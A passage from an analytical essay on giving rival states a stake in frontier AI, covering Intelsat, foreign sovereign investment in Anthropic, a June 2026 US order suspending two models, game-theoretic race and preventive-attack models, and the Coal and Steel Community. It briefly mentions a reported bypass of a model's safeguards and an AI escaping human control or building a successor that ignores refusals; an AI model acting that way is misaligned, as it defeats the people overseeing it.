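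The American side therefore kept its promise even though doing so meant losing control, which is encouraging for a shared AI project. But all the parties had expected American technological dominance to shrink, so the partners could count on a stronger bargaining position later. With AI, the leader's advantage may grow instead, and Forethought accepts that this could make the United States less willing to trade away later influence. MacAskill's draft treaty also begins with interim terms, to be replaced by 2045 or five years after AGI, whichever comes sooner. If AGI gave the United States a decisive advantage, its partners might have to renegotiate after losing most of their leverage.

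The Soviet Union never held a stake in Intelsat. American officials kept the negotiations out of the United Nations, partly because they feared that the Soviets would delay them. The Soviet government also had little need for an international network, since most of its long-distance traffic was domestic. In 1971 it launched its own system, Intersputnik, with other socialist countries, but this remained far smaller than Intelsat.

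Neither superpower had much reason to attack the other's civilian network, because the armed forces used separate systems for their secrets and better telephone links did not threaten to make either side dominant. No member seized Intelsat, although COMSAT ran it from the United States. Each member physically held its own ground stations, so an American takeover of the satellites would not have delivered a working global network. Intelsat is good evidence that allies can share a valuable technology and that the leader will sometimes accept a smaller role. It does not show whether a share would have restrained the Soviet Union, which built its own system, as Bostrom concedes an AI rival might.

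### Foreign governments as shareholders

Some foreign states already own parts of American AI companies. Anthropic first accepted Middle Eastern sovereign wealth in September 2025, when Qatar's state fund joined a funding round that valued the company at $183 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). The news service Zawya reported that the fund invested twice more in 2026, most recently at a valuation of $965 billion. Singapore's sovereign fund GIC co-led the February 2026 round (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value*, 2026). GIC also co-led the next round, and Singapore's Temasek and Abu Dhabi's MGX were among the significant investors (GIC, 2026).

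MGX has the broadest position. It owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and its chairman is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026)). So foreign elites do have some of the financial interest in American AI that Bostrom describes.

Owning shares in these companies may bring little control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed as the company prepared to sell shares to the public, describes a single share that carries 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. A company belonging to the founders holds that share. Ordinary Class A shares have one vote each, and Class N shares, held mainly by business partners, normally have none. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) explains that the general vote fills three of the board's seven seats and a separate trust elects the other four. Amazon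 and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company in non-voting shares. Even an investor that bought every Class A share would have only 49.9% of the general vote and could not elect a director against the founders' wishes.

A Chinese state fund would also have to get past the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens foreign purchases. Bostrom says the committee can block a controlling stake and sometimes a large minority one, or approve a purchase on condition that the buyer accepts a cap on ownership or limits on its votes and access to information. He acknowledges that investors from countries under sanctions, or with strained relations with Washington, might need special waivers. Nobody expects American partners such as Qatar, Singapore and the Emirates to attack a data centre in the United States, but the host would be most reluctant to admit the country that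 shares are supposed to deter.

### The June 2026 order

On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company switched both models off for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It considered the evidence minor and disagreed with the order.

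Two weeks later the government allowed some American companies to use Mythos again (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic began restoring access the next day (Xinhua, 2026, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*).

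In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls to restrict foreigners' access to frontier AI. The order also fitted a wider pattern of interventions in particular companies without clear rules, which Axios described in *Trump's shadow AI policy*. In August the administration reportedly completed a framework for developers of the most capable models but kept its text private. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* described the framework as voluntary in name only.

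Washington had made no pledge of the kind Bostrom proposes, but the order would not have broken any of the main pledges on his list. The government did not nationalise Anthropic, tax it punitively or force any shareholder to sell. Foreign funds kept their shares throughout, but the citizens and governments of their home countries lost the use of models that the funds had helped to pay for. A permanent ban would have been closer to expropriation, since it would have destroyed much of the company's foreign revenue. Even then, losing access to the technology would have hurt a rival state more than the financial loss.

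A foreign shareholder could have done very little about the order. Votes would not have helped, because a board chosen entirely by foreign investors would have faced the same order. Holding shares in several companies, as MGX does, offers little protection when all of them are American. Bostrom notes that a government could sue a public benefit corporation (a company with a legal duty to serve a public purpose as well as its owners) for neglecting its mission, but obeying a government order is hard to describe as neglect. The company has a better chance in court. In a separate dispute, a federal court in California ruled in August that the Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. A lawsuit that took as long would have been little use against an order that lasted 18 days.

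A foreign government could put diplomatic pressure on Washington, but it could do that without owning shares. Bostrom suggests that, as a last resort, the government could seize any of the company's data centres on its own territory. That would punish the host country, but whether it would restore access depends on what the government could run on the seized machines.

Financial investors were still willing to buy. Anthropic's flotation in November and a private sale to its business partners raised nearly $120 billion before costs, and Zinner reported that the shares closed above their offer price that Friday. This supports Bostrom's belief that people trust American property law even when they know the government may interfere. But those buyers based the price they paid mainly on expected future profits, which a short interruption would barely affect.

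If a state had given up its own frontier project, the earlier illustrative values for a month's lead imply that 18 days without access would lower its chance of victory by about 2 percentage points, or by 18 points if AI were doing most of the research. The larger drop is enough to make an attack rational if it would do the attacker little harm. Owning shares would not make up for that loss, so a rival would have good reason to keep its own project running however many it had.

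## What formal models say about sharing the prize

A stake in a rival's AI changes what a state gets if the rival wins. Game theorists have studied this effect for more than a decade, mostly in models of races, where states choose how fast to go and how much risk to accept but cannot attack each other. Fewer models allow attacks, and those usually leave out the shared prize. A stake that leads states to race more cautiously might therefore do nothing to prevent an attack.

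### Enmity and the race to the bottom

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the level of "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

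Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e to it, provided the AI works. The cost is that a disaster becomes more likely by ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when

safety = μ/(en),

or at total safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams and μ = 0.5, maximum enmity produces a safety level of 0.25 and a 75% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity cuts that chance to 50%, and at e = 0.25 it disappears.

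Armstrong and colleagues list joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity, but they do not model a shared prize, which is easy to add. If two teams start at maximum enmity and the winner gives the loser a share S of its gains, winning is worth 1 − S and losing to a working AI is worth S. Enmity then falls from 1 to (1 − 2S)/(1 − S). A one-third share halves it, and a share of about 43% eliminates the danger in the example. Larger shares look much more useful here than in the earlier inequality because this model assumes that the winner always hands over the loser's share.

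A joint project would also show each side what the other can do, which raises the risk in this model. If both teams know each other's capability before they choose their safety levels, the risk rises from 75% to 83%. Adding a one-third share lowers it to 67%, so sharing and openness together are still safer than neither.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a later draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that learn over time and decide in each period whether to deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. Enmity either raised the risk of disaster or had no effect. States far behind tended to give up, but a highly hostile state that was behind and still capable was willing to cut corners on safety. The risk fell if that state caught up. Reducing enmity should therefore matter most for a capable rival that is only a little behind, which is China's position if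 it trails the United States by only months.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader can also get a laggard to hold back before anyone has won, by sharing knowledge with it. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), models a pact in which the laggard stops trying to win in exchange for that knowledge. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building weapons.

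Two states play for an unlimited number of periods. In each period, a state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. The leader can then share some of its knowledge with the laggard. Both states profit from ordinary AI discoveries, and the leader profits more from those that the laggard lacks. Any new discovery might also be transformative AI, which ends the contest. From then on, the winner gains τ each period and the loser loses κ.

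Under the pact, the leader gives the laggard one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. The laggard does no research. If either side breaks the deal, they go back to competing without any agreement.

Whether the pact holds can depend on the size of the gap between leader and laggard. A laggard that is very close would rather race, because it might win, while a leader that is very far ahead would rather keep its discoveries, because the laggard no longer threatens it. In one worked example, with τ = 1 and κ = 4, the pact works only when the gap is exactly two discoveries. At a gap of one the laggard breaks it, and at three or more the leader does. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It does not always appear. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard far enough behind will stay out of the race with or without a deal,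 and if they are worth a great deal, the pact fails at every gap.

Higher stakes can make this pact easier to keep. When the loser's penalty in the example falls from 4 to 1, the leader will not share at any gap, because it would lose less from a race. High stakes would probably help less in a model that includes an attack, since a large expected loss makes a laggard want to strike.

Payments can fail where sharing knowledge succeeds. If the leader only pays, the gap keeps growing until the laggard could no longer win a race, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. Expecting this, the laggard would start racing just before that point. The leader would expect that too and stop paying earlier still. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, so the deal fails from the start. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard could take it and race anyway. Stafford and Trager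 found this failure where ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is far off. In other cases, only payment works. Access to the leader's models over the internet would probably resemble payment, since the laggard would learn little about how to build them and would fall further behind.

The pact can work even if the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, because the two can agree on a fixed schedule of transfers. But an unlucky leader may have nothing new to hand over when a transfer is due. The laggard cannot distinguish this from cheating, so the pact can collapse even if neither side has cheated.

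The stake in this model is not meant to last beyond success. The leader keeps the last discovery, and the laggard pays κ for ever. The laggard accepts this because it would probably lose a race anyway and would have to pay for its own research. Before the last discovery, its ability to start racing again protects it. Neither side knows which discovery will be the last, which also helps. If the leader could see the breakthrough coming a few steps ahead, it could stop sharing early, and a laggard that expected this might not join.

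Stafford and Trager use the Non-Proliferation Treaty as their case study. In the late 1960s, several countries that could have built nuclear weapons within a decade insisted that the treaty guarantee them access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries are able to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. The evidence on civilian assistance is mixed, as some studies find that countries that receive it are more likely to seek weapons. The treaty also differs from an AI agreement because its other members accepted an existing inequality with states that had the bomb, while nobody knows how large an inequality a country behind in AI would be accepting.

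### How large a share would stop premature deployment?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calculated the share needed to stop states from deploying AGI too early. "Preemption" in the title means deploying before a rival does, not attacking it. The model has two identical states. Whichever deploys first pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI works and creates value V, of which the follower receives a share S. Otherwise both states suffer a loss D. The expected payoffs are:

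- first to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. A state will deploy as soon as leading is better, which happens when

V > I/((1 − 2S)π).

But deployment only pays in its own right if the first line is above zero, which requires

V > (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π).

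When V lies between these thresholds, a state deploys even though it expects to lose, because it expects to lose more by following. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". A worse disaster (a larger D) raises the second threshold but not the first, so it widens the region without deterring anyone.

The table uses I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 100.

| Follower's share | States deploy above | Deployment pays above | Width of the region |
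|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 25.0 |
| 20% | 20.8 | 46.9 | 26.0 |
| 30% | 31.3 | 53.6 | 22.3 |
| 40% | 62.5 | 62.5 | 0 |

A 20% share delays deployment but makes the region slightly wider, because it also reduces what the first state gains from deploying. Most of the improvement comes between 30% and 40%.

Tan's own formula for the critical share gives the same answer:

S* = (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D) = 20/50 = 0.4.

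Tan derives it differently, by comparing the first threshold with that of a planner who counts both states' losses. The planner would deploy above (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π, which is also 62.5. All three thresholds meet at S* whatever numbers are chosen.

So far the follower has been certain to receive its share. If it expects to receive it only with probability q, its expected share is qS, and the first threshold becomes I/((1 − 2qS)π). A leader could not sensibly promise more than half the prize, because if it kept that promise it would do better to come second. With S at most one half, q must be at least 0.8 for the expected share to reach 0.4. If the leader promises half the prize but the follower sees only an even chance that it will keep the promise, states will deploy once V passes 25, compared with 62.5 at an expected share of 0.4.

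The more dangerous the technology, the more reliable the leader's promise must be. If D is 1,000, q must be about 0.98 even when the leader promises half. If D stays at 100 but better safety research raises π to 0.95, q need only be 0.5. In reality q would depend on what the leader chose to do after winning, but Tan's model ends before that choice.

The model also seems to understate what the follower loses. Tan describes second place as a loss of sovereignty, but with S = 0 the follower neither gains nor loses from a rival's working AGI. Suppose the follower loses an amount K if its rival succeeds. With the figures in the table, once K exceeds 12.5, leading is better than following at any positive V, even if the follower is certain to receive half the prize. Sharing the money would then not make following the better choice unless the arrangement also protected the follower from domination.

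States may also disagree about whose AGI is safer. Suppose each gives its own system an 80% chance of working and its rival's only 70%. Without sharing, deploying first appears to reduce expected losses by D × 0.1 = 10. That offsets the whole downside of deployment, so each state would deploy even if the AGI was worth very little. A joint laboratory could remove this motive because both states would use the same system, but shares in a foreign company probably would not.

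The claim that worse disasters deter nobody is less secure, because it compares leading with following and leaves out the possibility that both states wait. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of losing control if they race. In this model, both states pause if the disaster would be bad enough. When the winner's advantage is smaller, a less severe disaster is enough to make a joint pause stable, and a stake could reduce that advantage. But in some range of cases, the leader pauses and the laggard races on to overtake it. Tan's result fits a race in which each state expects the other to deploy whatever happens. If states still believe that restraint might be mutual, fear of disaster can favour an agreement.

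### A model in which the laggard can attack

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, model preventive attack directly. State A is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and state B can attack before it does. A may be restrained, in which case it gains nothing from dominating B, or aggressive, in which case it gains V_D. Only A knows which. The game has three steps:

1. A sends a signal of restraint that costs, or could cost, an amount m.
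2. B sees the signal and either attacks or waits. An attack costs each side c.
3. If B has waited, A obtains its advantage and decides whether to dominate B. Domination costs B an amount V_B, which is larger than c. If A refrains, both sides get zero.

How useful the signal is depends on when A has to pay. A pays a sunk cost immediately, whatever it does later. Suppose domination is worth 100 to an aggressive A, which has already spent 30 on its signal. It ends up with 70 if it dominates B and −30 if it refrains, so domination is still better by 100. An aggressive state also gains more than a restrained one from avoiding an early war, so it would pay at least as readily, and B learns nothing from the payment. Instalment costs, which A pays later but cannot escape, fail for the same reason.

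Tying hands means arranging to suffer a penalty only if one breaks the promise. If dominating B is worth 100 to an aggressive A, a penalty of 30 still leaves A with a gain of 70. With a penalty of 120, A would lose 20, so it refrains. The promise is credible only if the penalty, m, is at least as large as the value of dominating B, V_D. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a country's reputation would be a large enough penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if they benefited, and other governments might have lost the power to punish anyone. A deposit that A recovers by keeping its promise, such as assets in escrow, must also be worth at least V_D.

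Intentions can also change. Suppose the signal has convinced B that A is restrained today, but B sees a probability p that A will have become aggressive by the time it gains its advantage. B then waits only if

p ≤ c/V_B.

Suppose B would lose 20 by attacking and 100 by being dominated. It would then tolerate up to a 20% risk of domination. If its rival had a 5% chance each year of becoming lastingly aggressive, the cumulative risk would exceed 20% within five years. An agreement that reassured B only about its rival's current government would therefore not be enough for a project expected to take a decade.

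These results assume that A will certainly gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think reassurance is easier in practice because B may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that A will get it, or that A would use it. For example, if B puts the first two at 50% each and the third at 40%, the risk of domination is 10%, which is within B's limit. If B were sure of the first two, the risk would be 40% and it would attack. Doubts about the technology can make up for a lack of trust, but they will tend to fade as the project approaches success. An agreement that was stable in the early years could then fail even if neither government had changed its intentions.

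### Revocable and irrevocable stakes as signals

The host state, at least, can revoke shares, votes and access to a model. Dividends that the leader has already paid are sunk costs, so they give it no reason to behave well later. Future dividends are weaker than instalment costs, since the leader can stop paying them. The damage from revoking the stake ties the leader's hands, for example if foreign investors would leave or American shareholders would lose money. Bostrom hopes that influential shareholders would defend foreign owners, which in these terms would increase m. That may work against an ordinary expropriation, where the government stands to gain little, but a loss of 15 in investment would not deter a state that could gain 100 by dominating its rival.

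Once the leader has given the laggard a copy of the model weights and computers to run them, it cannot take them back. In Patell and Guest's model, this transfer is weak evidence of good intentions, because an aggressive leader might also make it to avoid an attack. But it can change the payoffs in the last step by reducing both the laggard's loss from domination and the leader's gain. If the leader's gain fell to 25, the penalty of 30 that was too small before would be enough to deter domination.

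Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a measure that makes domination impossible or extremely difficult. A copy of the weights is at best a partial guarantee. Patell and Guest point out that the laggard would also need to know that the leader has no secret systems, which might require tracking large amounts of compute on the leader's territory. An AI that refused to help dominate other countries might still help build a successor that did not refuse. A current copy partly protects its owner against both problems, but less so as it ages.

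A stake can also combine features of both kinds. If the leader's own chips are in the laggard's territory, the leader has more to lose by betraying the laggard, which could then seize them. If the laggard can also run its copy of the model on those chips, it would lose less if the leader came to dominate it.

### Combining a share with an option to attack

Few models so far combine sharing the prize with preventive attack. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper, includes both cooperation and attack. In the simplest version of its model, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Later versions add repeated play, "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a first strike. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) notes proposals to use threats of sabotage to sustain cooperation between the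 two countries. In its own model, rivals see a firm's internal progress only after a delay. If states faced the same delay, a lagging state might have to decide whether to attack before it knew how far behind it was.

Adding a stake to Patell and Guest's game gives the inequality stated earlier for the laggard, in different notation, but that inequality leaves out the leader's incentives. Let G be what the laggard receives if the leader honours the stake. G comes out of the leader's payoff, so a leader that breaks the agreement keeps G as well as gaining V_D from domination. The penalty must therefore be at least V_D + G to deter it. Suppose an aggressive leader would gain 100 from domination and face a penalty of 120. Without a stake it refrains, because domination would leave it 20 worse off. If it also owes the laggard 40, keeping the agreement leaves it 40 worse off and breaking the agreement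 leaves it only 20 worse off, so it breaks the agreement. In this example, any stake worth more than 20 would make the leader break an agreement it would otherwise have kept.

Sharing can also lengthen the period of danger. In Tan's model, a larger share delays deployment, which leaves more time for safety research. If the laggard can attack, the delay also gives it more time to do so. Whether the delay helps overall depends partly on whether the two states use the extra time to reduce V_B, for instance by building up the laggard's own computing capacity.

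The leader is least likely to be tempted to break a shared-ownership agreement if doing so would lose it something the laggard contributes, which could be chips, raw materials, skilled staff or access to a large market. This loss would add to the penalty for breaking the agreement and, unlike a fine or damage to the leader's reputation, would not depend on anyone being able to punish the leader after it had won. But a leader with sufficiently advanced AI might learn to do without these contributions.

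## The European Coal and Steel Community

On 9 May 1950, the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting all French and German coal and steel production under a single High Authority. Schuman (1950), in *Declaration of 9 may*, promised that this would make war between the two countries "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". His plan led to the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg founded by treaty in 1951. The Community was the first of the institutions that grew into today's European Union, according to the European Union's *Schuman declaration May 1950*. France and Germany have not fought since, which makes the Community an appealing model for rivals who want to share something dangerous, though it is less clear how much of the peace it caused.

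### A rising Germany and failing controls

In 1950 France expected to become weaker relative to Germany. The Allies still occupied West Germany and limited its steel output. The International Authority for the Ruhr, which six Western governments had set up in 1949, decided how much coal Germany exported. But Jean Monnet, the planning official who devised Schuman's proposal, did not think such controls would last. Germany was already asking to raise its steel output from 11 to 14 million tonnes a year. In *Discussion paper by Jean Monnet (3 May 1950)*, Monnet (1950) predicted that France would refuse, the Americans would insist and France would eventually give in. By early 1951 German mills were producing at annual rates of 12 to 13.3 million tonnes, above the nominal limit of 11.1 million, although steel for Western defence did not count towards that limit.

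France had already tried force in 1923, when it occupied the Ruhr because Germany had not paid its war reparations, but German passive resistance defeated the occupation, as Prospect's *How coal and steel built the EU* recounts. A German promise to stay peaceful would have faced Fearon's commitment problem once Germany had recovered.

Schuman addressed this fear in a private letter to the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, who summarised it in his memoirs, *Erinnerungen* (Adenauer, 1976). Schuman wrote that people in France were afraid Germany would attack once it had recovered, and he supposed that Germans wanted security too. He argued that rearmament showed up first as higher output of coal, iron and steel, so a joint organisation would let each country notice the first signs of it in the other.

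The letter offered much less than the public declaration, because a warning would have given France time to react but would not have made war impossible. According to the historian Alan Milward, Monnet's team kept the declaration deliberately vague and drew attention to the High Authority as the promise of a permanent end to Franco-German enmity.

Even the warning might have been unreliable. A tank of the period weighed roughly 45 tonnes, so 5,000 tanks would have contained about 225,000 tonnes of metal. That is less than 2% of an annual steel output of 13 million tonnes, and the annual rate of German output had just varied by 1.3 million tonnes within six months. Production figures could have revealed a mobilisation on the scale of the Second World War, but to notice a smaller build-up, inspectors would have had to know what the steel was used for. The Allies kept control of those uses for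 themselves. The Foreign Office (1951) recorded that in May 1951 French officials told their British and American colleagues that limits on German steel capacity should end once the treaty was ratified, but that the Allied Military Security Board would go on controlling the uses of finished steel.

### Pooled control, separate owners

The Treaty of Paris pooled the members' authority over coal and steel but left every mine and steel mill where it was, with its existing owner. CVCE's online archive has the full text, *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951). The High Authority had nine members, no more than two of them from any one country. They decided by majority and could not take instructions from governments. A Council of ministers represented the governments, and the High Authority needed its consent to use some of its powers.

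| Subject | What the High Authority could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Demand data and send inspectors with the powers of local tax officials | It had to protect business secrets |
| Investment | Make loans, demand plans in advance and give an opinion on them | It could block outside finance only for plans that needed forbidden subsidies or protection |
| Prices | Set maximum or minimum prices | It had to consult the Council |
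| Cartels and mergers | Ban cartels, vet mergers and break up illegal ones | Firms could appeal to the Community's court |
| Glut | Impose production quotas | The Council had to agree |
| Shortage | Divide coal and steel among the members | A unanimous Council could decide otherwise |

Germany's neighbours had the most to gain from the rule on shortages. If ministers could not agree unanimously on how to divide scarce coal, the High Authority would divide it, regardless of where it had been mined, so Germany could not keep its coal at home by voting no. French officials said they had designed the procedure partly to stop Germany, which was not yet in NATO, from disregarding the needs of Western defence.

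Enforcement depended on the members. The High Authority could fine a firm that hid information up to 1% of its annual turnover, but national authorities had to collect the money through their own legal procedures. If a government broke the rules and two-thirds of the Council agreed, the High Authority could withhold payments to it or let other members retaliate in the coal and steel trade. The treaty ran for fifty years and had no withdrawal clause, but a government that had decided on war could still have expelled the inspectors and kept the mills.

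The treaty was also a trade between France and Germany. France gave up its controls over the Ruhr and accepted a common authority over its own industry. In return it gained access to German coal on the same terms as German buyers, and a lasting say in how Germany ran its heavy industry. Germany accepted inspection and gave up the right to favour its own buyers, but the other members did the same, and Adenauer wanted equal treatment. Edward Heath, a future British prime minister, told Parliament in June 1950 that political considerations entirely governed the German attitude and that Germany would make economic sacrifices for an agreement (Spartacus Educational, *Schuman Plan*).

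According to the Foreign Office's *Schuman Plan* (1951), a memorandum to the British cabinet, the French government intended to tell Germany at the signing that the Ruhr Authority and the steel limits would end, but only after all six parliaments had ratified the treaty. Under the final agreement, contained in the Foreign Office's *Termination of the Functions of the International Authority for the Ruhr* (1952), the Ruhr Authority would stop dividing German coal on the day the High Authority took over the power to allocate coal in a shortage, and would close when the common coal market opened. At least one of the two bodies would therefore oversee German coal throughout the transition. A German commentary in the CVCE archive welcomed the end of the old restrictions as material and political progress.

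### A weak High Authority

In *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community*, Alter and Steinberg (2007) call the Community "mainly a paper tiger". The tariffs and quotas that its members abolished when the common market for coal opened in February 1953 were not in force at the time. France continued to control domestic steel prices, in violation of the treaty. Germany resisted the break-up of its large steel groups, and the effort to break them up had ended by 1958.

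The High Authority made firms publish their prices, but many charged different ones. The High Authority admitted this in 1954 and allowed prices to differ from the published ones by up to 2.5%. French and Italian steel producers challenged the allowance, and the Community's court ruled it illegal. Alter and Steinberg remark that the High Authority was the only participant truly held to the rules.

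A glut of coal then gave the High Authority a chance to show its usefulness. It asked the Council to recognise a "manifest crisis", which would have allowed it to impose production quotas. Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands wanted help from the Community, but Germany, France and Italy rejected the request on 14 May 1959. Laybourn (1959) reported the decision for Le Monde in *France, Germany and Italy categorically reject High Authority plan*.

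France objected to identical measures for countries at different points in the economic cycle, and Germany feared a move towards central planning, according to CVCE (1997). The member countries also had their own interests to protect. The French thought that cutting production would shift Belgian unemployment to France, and hinted that they might disobey an order to do so. The German economics minister preferred tariffs on coal from outside the Community, while Italy wanted to keep buying cheap American coal (Time, *Old Habits*).

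The voting rules made this outcome likely. If the six members split evenly, a proposal could pass only if two of its supporters each produced at least a fifth of the Community's coal and steel by value. Only Germany and France produced that much, so together they could block anything that needed the Council's consent. The High Authority was supposed to restrain these two states, but it had the least power over them and the most over individual firms.

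Governments did eventually let the High Authority's successor, the European Commission, act. In 1981, after years of expensive national rescues, the Council declared a manifest crisis in steel, and compulsory quotas then covered about 80% of steel products. Alter and Steinberg think the treaty's approaching end made this easier, because governments did not have to fear giving up the powers for good. The treaty expired on schedule in 2002.

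### What kept the peace?

John Gillingham, whom Alter and Steinberg quote, thought the Community mattered politically even though few of its policies had any demonstrable effect. He credited the Schuman Plan with ending the contest to dominate heavy industry that had wrecked earlier attempts to reorganise Europe. Hoerber (2017), in *Revisiting John Gillingham, Coal, Steel, and the Rebirth of Europe, 1945-1955*, summarises his verdict as the "success of a failure". The Community achieved little in coal and steel, but it helped turn a French policy of holding Germany down into a partnership.

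Alter and Steinberg, citing Milward, also stress national interest. France expected the occupation to end and wanted to prevent Germany from regaining sole control of its industry. French reconstruction plans depended on German resources, especially coking coal for steelmaking. Access to German coal helped less than France had hoped, because American coking coal became cheap and plentiful.

These accounts explain why France stopped treating German recovery as a threat, but they do not show that Germany would otherwise have attacked. American, British and French troops were stationed in West Germany, and the Soviet army occupied the east. West Germany relied on the United States for protection against the Soviet Union, so attacking France would have meant fighting its own protector. Gillingham himself concluded that European integration could succeed only under the conditions of the Cold War,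 when the threat of nuclear war made the old Franco-German quarrel seem small.

German rearmament is the clearest test of Schuman's mechanism. In the early 1950s the same six countries planned a European Defence Community, in which German soldiers would serve in a joint European army. According to Oikonomia's *Germany and a United Europe*, Adenauer saw both this and the Schuman Plan as steps towards political union. France rejected the Defence Community in 1954, so pooling coal and steel had not made it willing to pool its army. It acted partly out of fear of German soldiers, but Alter and Steinberg emphasise its reluctance to give up more sovereignty.

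The Western European Union, a looser defence arrangement, replaced the failed plan (Otto von Habsburg Foundation, 2020). West Germany joined it and NATO in 1955 and then raised its own army, while the Coal and Steel Community was fully in operation. The High Authority did not prevent this rearmament, and was not needed to detect it because Germany's allies had openly agreed to it. France could tolerate a German army that served within NATO while American troops remained in Europe.

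The Community looks like a minor obstacle to German rearmament against France compared with the other obstacles Germany faced. Even without the Community, Germany almost certainly could not have rearmed before 1955, because the occupying powers would have stopped it. After 1955 it had the industry to rearm with or without the Community, but a war against France would still have meant losing American protection and facing American forces. From 1960 France also had nuclear weapons.

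The better case for the Community is that, without a common authority, France might have obstructed German recovery for longer. Monnet feared that an expanding Germany would look east for markets and then for political agreements. A resentful Germany outside the Western alliance would have been more dangerous than the one that emerged. But Monnet also expected France to give in to American pressure anyway, so the most likely alternative was perhaps the same German recovery beside a more frightened France. Statistical studies of trade and war cannot show what would have happened between these two countries.

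Germany kept its side of the bargain after becoming the stronger economy, though sometimes slowly. In 1961 the court ruled that a German bonus for miners was an illegal subsidy, and Germany repealed it three years later. Germany also accepted being a permanent net contributor to the European budget. These are signs of restraint, but Germany had little to gain from breaking the agreement, because coal was in surplus and control of steel no longer decided who would win a major war.

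### What an AI version would need

In 1950 the United States was stronger than both France and West Germany, had troops in West Germany, the rising power of the two, and wanted them to cooperate. No outside power has that role with the United States and China today. Nor do they share an enemy like the Soviet Union. They may both fear terrorists or an AI that escapes human control, but so far neither fear has made them depend on each other for defence. The Community could be weak because NATO and the American army provided security, which an AI agreement would have to provide by itself.

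The Community also had more time than an AI agreement might. The increase in steel output that worried Monnet was 27%, and new steel mills take years to build. Almost three years passed between Schuman's declaration and the opening of the coal market. If a lead of a few months in AI could be decisive, negotiators would not have three years, and if members ignored a rule for a year, one of them might lose its security.

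The Community spread its assets over six countries, an arrangement that AI proposals could copy more easily. No member could seize the whole system by taking over one site. A joint laboratory in one country, or the single facility of the MAGIC proposal, would lack this protection. Data centres mirrored across countries would offer more of it, although they would be easier to seize than a coalfield. When the French occupied the Ruhr in 1923, they needed German miners and railway workers to cooperate, whereas a few specialists can run a data centre and copy its models.

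Inspection is probably the most useful feature to borrow. Large stocks of advanced chips, like steel mills, are hard to hide, but counting chips would not show how they were being used, just as a steel total does not show what the steel is for. Inspectors would need to check whether the chips were serving customers or training a secret model. They would also need a way to enforce their findings without the consent of the two largest members.

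The bargain may be harder to reproduce. France could offer Germany relief from controls that Germany resented and that France expected to lose anyway. Limits on chip exports to China are the nearest American equivalent. If Washington concluded that China would soon make comparable chips, it could offer to lift the limits in exchange for inspection rights while China still valued the offer. In November 2026, however, Washington was tightening the limits.

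## Iran and shared uranium enrichment, from Eurodif to the strikes of 2025 and 2026

A uranium enrichment plant resembles frontier AI more closely than the German steel industry did, because it can make the material for a bomb in days or weeks, while Germany could have turned its steel into an army only over several years. In the 1970s Iran bought a stake in a French enrichment plant but never received any fuel from it. From 2005, Iranian officials and foreign experts proposed ways for other countries to own part of a plant in or near Iran, but nobody built one. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's own plants in June 2025 and began a longer war with Iran in February 2026.

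### From reactor fuel to bomb material

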